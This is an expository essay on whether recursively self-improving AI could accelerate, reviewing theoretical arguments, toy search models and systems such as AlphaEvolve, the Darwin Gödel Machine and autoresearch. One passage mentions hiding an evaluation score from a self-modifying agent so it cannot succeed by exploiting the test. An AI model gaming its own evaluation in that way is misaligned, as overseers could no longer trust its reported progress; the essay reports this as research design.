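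Levin's search is consistent with the theorem. If a problem has one right answer among a million and no pattern, the shortest program that solves it will usually just output the answer. That program is about 20 bits long, so the search is slowed by a factor of about a million and takes roughly as long as testing every answer. Levin's search is faster only when a pattern lets a shorter program compute the answer.

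In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy cites the theorem as a reason a universal search through possible minds would be infeasible, since he says we have no information to narrow it. Such a search probably is infeasible, but Levin's slowdown is enough to explain why. Researchers do have information about which AI designs work, and so would an AI that had read their papers.

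### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist, because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for being an octopus. He concluded that nobody could make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by tuning its brain alone, because its body and environment would have to develop too.

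Yudkowsky answered him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He used the example of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the results, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule has a small advantage that almost disappears after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule will learn this, while the fixed rule will keep predicting 73 per cent. A person can notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails and predict each flip, whereas Laplace's rule would learn only that a third of the flips are heads.

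If every sequence of flips were equally likely, none of these predictors would do better than guessing. But then a thousand heads in a row would not make another head more likely, whereas in the real world they do. Of the kinds of pattern that do occur, a person can predict more than Laplace's rule can, and Laplace's rule can predict more than the fixed rule. An intelligence explosion only requires a system to be "more general" in this sense, so Chollet's use of the theorem fails.

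Chollet is more convincing when he says that a mind needs experience to become good at anything in particular. Yudkowsky accepts that it needs some but points out that the amount could be small, citing AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. In few subjects, though, is experience as easy to get as it is in Go.

The essay also claimed, independently of the theorem, that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, because most of our ability to solve problems is in our shared tools and knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but couldn't run new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast. He guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed progress up by at most a factor of five. He offered no data for either number, but by his own guess, progress would speed up much less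 than thinking did.

### Mahoney's complexity limit

Another theoretical objection concerns algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) includes, among the arguments against recursive self-improvement, the claim that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity.

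He later worked out a limit for a program that repeatedly rewrites itself without outside information. Anyone could recreate the nth version from the first version, an instruction to keep rewriting, and the number n. Writing K for complexity,

K(version n) ≤ K(version 1) + about log₂ n + a constant

A million rewrites can therefore add only about 20 bits, and a billion about 30. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

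The calculation is sound, but complexity is a poor measure of ability. Replying to Mahoney on the same mailing list, Thomas McCabe (2008) pointed out that the complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few factors of ten of a single PC's, but that this doesn't limit their usefulness or how much thinking they could do to the same degree. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* adds that random noise has the greatest complexity, so a program could raise its own complexity by adding random bits to itself without getting any better at mathematics.

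Complexity also doesn't measure running time. A program that sorts 20 names by trying every order may have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, while another program of similar length can do it with about 70 comparisons. Replacing the first with the second would be an enormous improvement but would barely change the complexity. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point, that a program can improve by finding faster programs that do the same job.

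By Mahoney's measure, AlphaGo Zero learned almost nothing, although it went from random moves to superhuman play. Its trained network contained millions of numbers, but a computer could in principle recreate them all from the rules of Go, the training program and a record of the random choices. If those choices came from a standard random-number program, even the record would be short.

Most AI systems take in information from outside. A learning program can learn from a library of text while its source code stays the same length. Mahoney estimated that people can learn about a billion bits, using brains that grow from about ten million bits of genetic information. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes, he proposed a definition of recursive self-improvement that excludes outside information, and therefore machine learning, education and evolution. So his limit doesn't apply to an AI that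 reads papers or runs experiments in the world. It does mean that a closed system can't discover facts that its starting code and data don't determine, such as how a new drug affects patients.

### Knowledge as saved search

Denis thought that a completely general solver was "useless general", and that it needed some context to narrow the problem. Achille and Soatto give a mathematical version of this for problems with checkable answers. They consider the greatest speed-up that an ideal universal solver could get from training data:

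log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the data, and I is the number of bits of information they share, or roughly how much shorter the solution's description becomes given the data. Each shared bit halves the search time, so data unrelated to the solution saves no time. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe and the data supplies 80 of them, the search only has to find the other 20. For a program that runs in one second, this takes 12 days instead of 4 × 10²² years.

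A system can also save time later by computing in advance, as AlphaGo Zero did, but then it has to do the search during training. Achille and Soatto warn that a system with enough computing power could score well by brute force without learning anything that would help with the next problem. They would therefore measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing power.

Levin's search can reach any possible design but has no information about where to look. A general learner can do better by using what it learns to decide which changes to test. If it learns nothing relevant to AI design, its generality won't make the search any faster.

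## Models of programs that search for better programs

Levin's search never changes its own method. A self-improving program might do better, because each new version could also be better at searching and so need less work to search the rest of the space of programs. A few small mathematical models and simulations of this process give results ranging from almost no acceleration to sudden jumps, mostly because they make different assumptions about the space.

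### Logarithmic returns

Yudkowsky set out, without endorsing it, a sceptical argument that an AI needs exponentially more work for each further gain of the same size. The return on w units of work is then about log(w). Using natural logarithms, a million units return 13.8 and a billion return 20.7, so a thousand times the work increases the return by only 50 per cent.

The AI can then reinvest what it gained. Yudkowsky first wrote the total return as

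log(w) + log(log(w)) + log(log(log(w))) + …

and claimed that the sum would converge very quickly. Readers pointed out that it doesn't. If w is a million, the first four terms are 13.8, 2.6, 0.97 and −0.04, and the fifth would be the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The series also makes a more basic mistake. Its second term is the return on 13.8 units of work starting from nothing, as though the AI had lost the benefit of the first million.

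Yudkowsky's revised paper adds the gain to the original work instead:

log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), …

These are successive estimates of the same return, so they should not be added. For a million units, the first two are 13.81551 and 13.81552, and later estimates hardly change. Reinvesting the gain therefore raises the return by about one part in a million.

This still describes a single investment, whereas a real system would keep working. Yudkowsky suggested that a differential equation would be more faithful to the argument. If y is everything the system has accumulated, then

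dy/dt = log(y)

He noted that this gives almost the same growth as a constant rate. A system that starts with y at a million speeds up by 5 per cent when y doubles, and doubles its speed only when y reaches a trillion. So the argument, if correct, rules out an explosion, but it doesn't imply that progress stops, because this process has no ceiling, unlike one with k below 1.

It also matters what the logarithm measures. In the equation above, it gives the absolute gain per unit of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which it gives the proportional gain:

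dA/dt = A log(A)

A system that starts at 10 reaches 100, 10,000 and 100 million after successive equal intervals. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this growth is faster than any exponential, although the value never becomes infinite. "Logarithmic returns" can therefore describe either steady progress or an explosion.

The sceptical argument also assumes that the AI gets more time to search but never a better way of searching. That is reasonable for a program that tests candidates blindly, but the main reason to expect self-improvement to accelerate is that the AI could improve how it searches.

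### Wang's network of programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes a model in which the search method changes. The model has a finite set of programs that write other programs, and one of them is the target. At each step, the current program writes a candidate at random, according to its own fixed probabilities. If the candidate has a better score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise the current program tries again.

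A program's score is the expected number of steps from that program to the target, so a lower score is better. The score measures how useful the program is as an ancestor, which may have little to do with how well it performs any other task. In Wang's example with four programs, called A to D here, A is the target.

| Current program | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | Writes D | Expected steps to A |
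|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 4/3 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 8/3 |
| D | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | about 3.06 |

Wang calculates the scores by working backwards from A. B writes A three times in four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. C writes A only one time in four, and would need four steps if the system accepted nothing else. But the system also accepts B, which has a better score than C. If E is the expected number of steps from C, then

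E = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½ × E

The 1 is the step C has just taken, and the last term covers the half of cases in which C writes itself or D and has to try again. Solving this gives E = 8/3. D cannot write A, but it takes about 1.72 steps on average to write B, and B needs another 4/3 steps, for a total of about 3.06. D therefore reaches the target faster than a program that guesses at random and accepts only A.

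Wang then simulated much larger sets, with up to 2²⁰ programs, or just over a million. In each set, one program was equally likely to write any program in the set, while each of the others could write only a random selection of 10 to 100. Starting from the first program, the expected number of steps to the target was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the number of programs added only a few steps. Wang also ran the process 100 times on one set of 2²⁰ programs, and it found the target every time.

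The search is short because the programs form a network with short routes between almost any two of them. Each program can write about 55 others on average, so about 55 programs can write the target. Roughly 3,000 can write one of those 55, and about 166,000 can write one of those 3,000. One more link is enough to reach all million programs. The system still has to wait for the current program to write a useful candidate, but each program can write only a few candidates, and the score prevents the system from accepting one that is further from the target. If every program wrote all the others with equal probability, changing programs would make no difference, and the search would take about a million steps.

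However, the system needs the scores before it can start, and calculating them means working backwards from the target, so someone has to know which program is best before the search begins. Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores takes longer than trying every program. The model shows that a vast space can contain short routes to the best design, but not that anyone could find them quickly.

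*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program searching for improvements can meet three conditions at once: it always finishes, it never recommends a change that isn't an improvement, and it always finds an improvement if its list of proposals contains one. The proof uses a candidate that runs the searcher on the candidate's own case, then performs badly if chosen and well if rejected. This is a weak limit on speed, because a real system can give each candidate a time limit and accept that it will miss some improvements.

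A system that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code must estimate which agents will have good descendants. Two systems chose which agents to modify by their scores on programming tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) later found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 between those scores and how good each agent's best descendant became. Pooling the test results of an agent's descendants gave a better prediction, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87, but it requires building and testing some descendants first.

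The better predictions also made only a small difference to the final result. All three systems started with an agent that solved 24 of 60 programming problems. The new system found one that solved 34, while the earlier two reached 32 and 30, so its two-problem lead over the better of them could easily be chance.

### niplav's mountain range

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2020), simulates a search for better programs without needing scores calculated in advance. The search space is a grid with one to eight dimensions, where each cell represents a program and the cell's height represents the program's intelligence. An algorithm for drawing artificial mountain ranges sets the heights, so neighbouring cells usually have similar heights.

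The system starts in a random cell. Its intelligence is the height of that cell multiplied by its resources, which grow by 0.1 per cent per step whatever it finds. In each step, it does two things:

1. It looks at the adjacent cells and moves to the highest if that is higher than its own.
2. It checks every cell in a box around its position and moves to the highest one.

The number of cells in the box grows with the square of the system's intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent checks four times as many cells in one step. niplav calls the box size fairly arbitrary, but the results depend heavily on it.

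niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, for 2,048 steps. Nine runs had at least one sudden jump in intelligence after the first step: four had one, four had two, and one had three. Those nine were on the grids with more than a million cells, and none of the five smaller grids produced a jump. In one four-dimensional grid, a single jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent.

When the system is on the highest cell in its box, it stays there and becomes more intelligent only as its resources grow. The box gradually covers more of the grid, and once it includes a higher peak, the system jumps there at once. The extra intelligence widens the box further, which may bring an even higher peak within reach.

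The box covers nearly all of a small grid before a late jump can happen. For example, one three-dimensional grid was 65 cells wide, and the system started at a height of 11.5. The table shows the system's first three searches.

| Search | Width of the box | Largest share of the grid it could cover | Height found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cells | 0.4% | 79 |
| Second | 36 cells | 17% | 173 |
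| Third | 62 cells | 87% | 246 |

niplav lists this as a run with no jumps, although the system became 21 times as intelligent in three steps. After that, it stayed at the same height and improved only through its resources. The small grids therefore did not produce slower takeoffs. Their takeoffs were over almost as soon as they began.

The model makes these searches look faster than they should because every round has the same generation time, however many trials it contains. The third search could check over 200 times as many cells as the first, but it still took one step. If the growth in resources represents computing power that doubles every 18 months, each step lasts about 19 hours. If each trial took as long in the third search as in the first, the third search would take about six months.

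Some of the suddenness also comes from using a grid, because the box can only widen by whole cells. In the eight-dimensional grid, the box's reach in each direction grows from three cells to four when intelligence passes 150. That change makes the box about ten times as large, before allowing for the edges of the grid.

niplav lists several other problems with the model. The space of possible programs is probably more like an infinite branching tree than a finite grid. Most programs would have no intelligence at all, whereas very few cells have a height of zero. A capable AI would rule out whole regions by reasoning about them, and would not check the same cells again in every step. There was also only one run per grid, on a laptop, and even the largest grid had just 43 million cells. niplav calls the conclusions "very haphazard" and hopes that sceptics will change the assumptions to see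 when the jumps disappear.

### Less work for the next improvement

Wang and niplav measure how quickly a system reaches a good program. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, asks whether each improvement makes the next one easier. A system meets his criterion, positive recursive gain, if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for its own next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where this happens over successive generations.

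He judges each improvement relative to the system that made it. Otherwise a system could seem to be getting better at self-improvement only because it was closer to a fixed goal. The compiler that runs on its own code fails the criterion because a second round normally yields no further improvement, even though the first round made the compiler faster.

Sunehag's example of a system that passes is a search procedure that organizes a list as it works. The list contains all 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s in a random order, and the first task is to find 0000. The procedure divides the strings by their first digit, then divides those beginning with 0 by their second digit, and so on until only 0000 is left. It keeps the other groups, so when it next has to find 1000, it can begin with the eight strings that start with 1.

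| Round | String to find | Digits read | Instructions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0000 | 30 | 735 |
| Second | 1000 | 14 | 598 |
| Third | 1100 | 6 | 525 |
| Fourth | 1110 | 2 | 484 |

Each round lets the procedure find two more strings within a fixed number of instructions, and each takes less work than the one before. To confirm the cause, Sunehag considers undoing the first division made in a round. The next round then takes as much work as the round before it, so the whole saving comes from that division.

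The gains are small, however. The last round takes about two thirds as many instructions as the first, because 459 instructions in every round go to bookkeeping and to writing out the old and new versions of the system. A longer list doesn't help much. By Sunehag's formula, with a list of about a million strings, the first round would take 42 million instructions and the last 25 million. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee a large speed-up.

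The work a task requires also cannot keep decreasing forever. If work is counted in whole steps, a task that starts at 735 steps can get shorter at most 734 times. After that, a system can keep improving only if it makes larger improvements with the same amount of work, or if the limits on its resources change.

Whether a given value of r, the returns to research, meets the criterion depends on how work is measured. In Forethought's example with an r of 1.71, each doubling of software efficiency takes more papers than the last but less computation, so the criterion is met if work is measured in computation but not if it is measured in papers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes less computation than the last whenever r is above 1.

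Sunehag also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time when the criterion fails. More people and machines can work in parallel and share results so that others don't repeat the work. AI can also replace human work with a larger amount of computation. Suppose a laboratory can supply 1,000 hours of human work and a million hours of chip time each week, and people and chips can work at the same time.

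| Improvement | Human hours | Chip hours | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 1 million | 4 weeks |
| Second | 2,000 | 2 million | 2 weeks |
| Third | 1,000 | 4 million | 4 weeks |

The second improvement takes twice as much computation as the first but half as long, because human work was the bottleneck. By the third, the chips have become the bottleneck and the speedup has disappeared. An observer who saw only the first two improvements might conclude that the AI was getting better at improving itself, even though each improvement took more computation than the last.

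Teams of AI agents make a similar trade, using more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to finish sooner. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's results for a computer security benchmark. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents working together used about twice as many tokens, and 16 agents used about four times as many. If all 16 worked at the same speed as the single agent, they could still finish in about a quarter of the time.

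### What the results depend on

Each model's result depends on an assumption about where better programs are and how a searcher can reach them. Wang's searches are short because random links connect distant parts of the space, so a poor program may be only a few steps from the best one. In niplav's grid, a system can search only the area near it, and the jumps happen because a higher peak lies just beyond the part it has searched.

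If niplav's landscape were flat except for one tall peak, the system would have almost no chance of finding the peak. The system's resources grow less than eightfold during a run, so on the longest one-dimensional grid, its box would end up about 120 cells wide out of nearly 17 million. A smooth landscape with one broad hill would produce steady climbing or one rapid rise at the start. The late jumps require several separate peaks at suitable distances.

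Sunehag's example depends on the order of the tasks. He chose the strings so that each search could use a group left over from the one before. If the second task had been to find 0001, the first search would already have isolated it, and the second search would have made no new divisions to help the third. In AI research, an improvement might likewise help with the next problem or be useless for it, and nobody can choose the order in which problems arise.

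A model by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives intelligence a much smaller role. The landscape is rugged, which means that the value of one choice depends on several others. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time and keeps those that help. Its intelligence, i, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a share s of the hypotheses would help, the chance that a test succeeds is

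i + (1 − i)s

If 1 per cent of hypotheses would help, an agent with an intelligence level of i = 0.9 succeeds in about 90 per cent of its tests and an agent with i = 0.1 in about 11 per cent, so the first progresses about eight times as fast. If half of the hypotheses would help, the first agent progresses only 1.7 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which is nine here. In Luuk's simulations of these two agents, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

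This suggests a limit on how much choosing experiments better can speed up progress. If one in ten of a laboratory's experiments already succeeds, choosing perfectly from the same list could make progress at most ten times as fast. The possible gain is far larger for a searcher that starts by choosing almost blindly. But the limit follows largely from Luuk's definition of intelligence. His agents never become more intelligent, and they can't think of an experiment that would settle ten questions at once. An AI that could think of such experiments might progress much faster than the formula allows.

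The other models also assume that a system never has to accept a worse program. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops this assumption. In this model, programs design their successors on an infinite branching tree and never return to an earlier design. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris shows that fitness, which measures this share of computing power, need not rise over time and can fall towards zero, because every available successor might be worse than its parent.

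Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then converges on the highest level that any reachable program has. In practice, developers can usually keep an old model and return to it, so steady decline is unlikely. But convergence could take any amount of time. A lineage might also have to pass through worse designs before it finds a better one, and a system that accepts only immediate improvements would never do so.

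No one has measured these properties of the space of AI designs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics of recursive self-improvement poorly understood and suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict future gains from measurements of earlier ones. Researchers could start by giving successive AI systems the same computing budget, asking each to improve on itself by a comparable amount, and counting the trials it needs. A falling count would support Sunehag's kind of self-improvement, while a count that rose tenfold with each gain would support the argument from logarithmic returns.

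## What happens when a system improves only part of itself

The models above give each program a single score, so every improvement counts in full. Real AI systems have many parts, and a large improvement to one part may barely affect the whole. Pass-through is the share of an improvement in one part that carries over to the whole system. When it is low, a self-tuning program can do its own job extremely well and still have little effect on the pace of AI progress.

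### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues split software efficiency, A, into the efficiencies of two processes, A₁ and A₂. Both processes are necessary, but AI helps to improve only the second. Efficiency is the inverse of computing cost, so if the two costs add,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, so each process accounts for half of the total cost of 2. The table shows what happens when A₂ rises and A₁ stays fixed.

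| A₂ | Total cost | Overall efficiency, compared with the start | Pass-through of the next small improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 times | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.82 times | 9% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.98 times | 1% |

If two processes each use one unit of resources and only the second improves, overall efficiency can never quite double, because the first still uses its full unit. The fraction of each small efficiency gain in the second process that carries over to the whole system equals that process's share of total resource use, so it shrinks as the process uses less.

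This also weakens the feedback. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

direct effect + loop × pass-through + change in pass-through > 1

where the last term is the percentage by which pass-through changes when A₂ rises by 1 per cent. When costs add, that term is always pass-through minus 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.7 and the loop has a strength of 2. At the start, the total is 0.7 + 1 − 0.5, or 1.2, and the whole system accelerates. By the time A₂ has doubled, the total is only 0.7.

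In this example, overall progress stops accelerating when A₂ has risen by 31 per cent and overall efficiency by 13 per cent. But A₂ itself keeps accelerating until it is almost six times its starting value, so someone who measured only A₂ would see what looked like an explosion long after the whole system had begun to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

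A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own limit. A kernel, a short routine that does one basic calculation on a chip, might run at 50 per cent of the highest possible efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. If it takes up a tenth of training time, reaching the limit saves only 5 per cent of the total. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more, so only some parts of AI have such low limits.

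The model assumes that the total is a sum of separate parts, but some totals are products. For example, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Halving both cuts the total to a quarter, and neither improvement reduces the value of the other. A faster kernel shortens only part of each step, whereas a change that lets the AI system learn in fewer steps shortens the whole run.

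### Automated search before language models

Programs have long tuned parts of AI systems. Developers must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers in a network or the size of its adjustments during training. They used to choose them by hand or try every combination on a coarse grid. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random choices often work better. A hundred trials on a grid of two settings test only ten values of each, while a hundred random trials test a hundred, which helps a lot if only one setting matters.

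Other methods learn from earlier trials. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides those trials into good and bad groups and proposes values more common in the good group. CMA-ES samples settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in.

Neural architecture search applied the same idea to network design. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a system in which one neural network proposed designs for others and was rewarded according to their accuracy. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) points out that such methods searched for ways to connect a network's parts but did not change the training data, the schedule or the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

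People often call all of this AutoML (automated machine learning). It produced better products, but they did not help with the next search. A more accurate image classifier cannot design image classifiers, so k, the return on reinvestment, was close to zero.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models can at least read and write the code being improved. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose the changes. A person supplies a problem description, a working program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, read promising earlier versions and write new ones. The evaluator tests these, and the best go into a database that supplies examples for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database keeps varied programs as well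 as high-scoring ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

AlphaEvolve has a much larger search space than AutoML did. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli said that an earlier system, FunSearch, needed researchers to provide a template for the algorithm. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole algorithms and needs far fewer evaluations to make a discovery.

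AlphaEvolve improved part of the training process for Gemini, the model it runs on. It made an important kernel 23 per cent faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only around 5 per cent. DeepMind had not chosen a trivial target. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that, according to Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, the team looks for the critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact.

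Some of AlphaEvolve's other results were larger or more widely useful. A new scheduling rule recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in transformers, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which covers the following year, adds that the system was regularly used to design Google's AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's training code probably had more waste left to remove than Gemini's.

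Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so savings in Gemini's training can help improve AlphaEvolve itself. But if Google used all the saved training time to make a better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's next gain rose in proportion, a 1 per cent saving would give a k of about 0.01, by the same arithmetic as in the compiler example. This estimate leaves out the savings in people's time, which may matter more. AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and in 2026 it took two days to find better rules for managing stored data, a job that had taken people months. These savings shorten the generation time but don't make the next improvement easier to find.

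People also have to work out what to ask for, and a faster search does little to shorten that work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how people used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve does not rewrite the program that runs its search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent can change its tools, its instructions and how it organizes its work, but not its underlying language model.

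In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of itself. The system then scores the copy on a set of programming problems. It keeps any copy that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

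Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agent had learned to view and replace specific lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best. It had started with only two basic tools, so some of the improvement came from catching up with what human engineers had already built. The best agent did about as well as the leading open-source system of the time but worse than the best private ones.

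Here there is some evidence that earlier gains made later ones easier. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, however good its successors became, scores rose at first but quickly levelled off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This makes sense because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task. But an agent's programming skill is only loosely linked to its ability to produce better agents. In tests of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

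Another test shows how one part can hold back another. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original agent, it solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, about the same as the older model had. In the improved agent, it solved 59.5 per cent. The original agent's crude tools had cancelled almost all of the newer model's advantage. Once the tools are good enough, the model probably becomes the limit, and the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the model.

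Later systems have changed other parts of the loop. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), modifies its own tools while working on a problem. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses an outer loop to rewrite an agent that optimizes AI code. Every version of the agent gets the same budget, so a better score means more progress for the same resources. The outer loop chooses versions by a score the agent cannot see, which makes it harder for the agent to succeed by exploiting the test.

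*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether gains accumulate. The original machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what to improve next. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure. The researchers let hyperagents improve themselves at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the part that proposes changes.

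Within 50 rounds, the agents these hyperagents produced had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 for agents produced by the original, untrained proposer. Moving only the improved proposer gave 0.62, while moving only the part that does the task gave 0.10, so the hyperagents mostly carried over skill at making improvements. Among other things, they had written themselves a memory of past attempts and a way to track which changes had worked.

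The starting score of 0 makes the gain look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, and fixing this accounted for part of the improvement. When the proposer could keep changing for 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave hyperagents a head start but no clearly higher final score. Zhang and colleagues write that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the method of choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed.

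### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. It gives an AI agent a small but real program for training a language model and lets the agent experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits the training code, trains the small model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text. It keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise. A person writes the agent's instructions.

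Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11 per cent faster, an average of about half a per cent each. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the larger model had twice as many layers as the one the agent experimented on, and Karpathy had thought the code was already fairly well tuned.

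Autoresearch's 11 per cent saving is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent, partly because autoresearch scored the entire training run instead of one routine, so the rest of the run could not dilute the gain. But the agent was improving a different and far weaker model than the one it ran on, so its gains did not make its next experiments better.

Fast progress on a small model also may not carry over to a large one. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR warns that what matters for a model this small probably differs greatly from what matters for one about a thousand times as large. Initial training is also only one part of AI development. If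 it were half the total cost, a 31-fold improvement in training would make the whole process only 1.94 times as efficient, by the formula above.

### Tuning or early self-improvement

Some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML. Kahn quotes Karpathy's reply that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* described the system as showing "sparks" of recursive self-improvement, but also said that every AI boom has had its AutoML moment.

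*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three attempts. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could edit the code freely. The table gives average results in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text, so lower is better.

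| Method | What it could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Language model (Qwen, 27 billion parameters) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| The same Qwen model | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

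A tuning method from 2011 did as well as one of the best language models of early 2026, with a difference far smaller than the variation between attempts. When the language model had to work alone within the 14 settings, it did worse than random choice. Using a larger model helped when it could edit the code, but not when it was limited to those settings. This suggests that a general learner gets much of its advantage from being able to make changes beyond the fixed settings, although Claude's knowledge was also useful within them when Claude could see what CMA-ES had learned.

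Li's experiment is more favourable to the view that language models do something new. Two models ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a system that could detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in results, and other settings for 6 per cent. After 50 experiments, the language models scored 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

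But the agents chose from a menu of 120 architectures, some of which were much worse than others, so architecture was bound to explain a lot of the variation. Li also found steep diminishing returns. On the fitted curve, halving the gap between the best score so far and the estimated limit would take about 545 times as many experiments. Much of the earlier progress had come from fixing four bugs in the system that ran the experiments.

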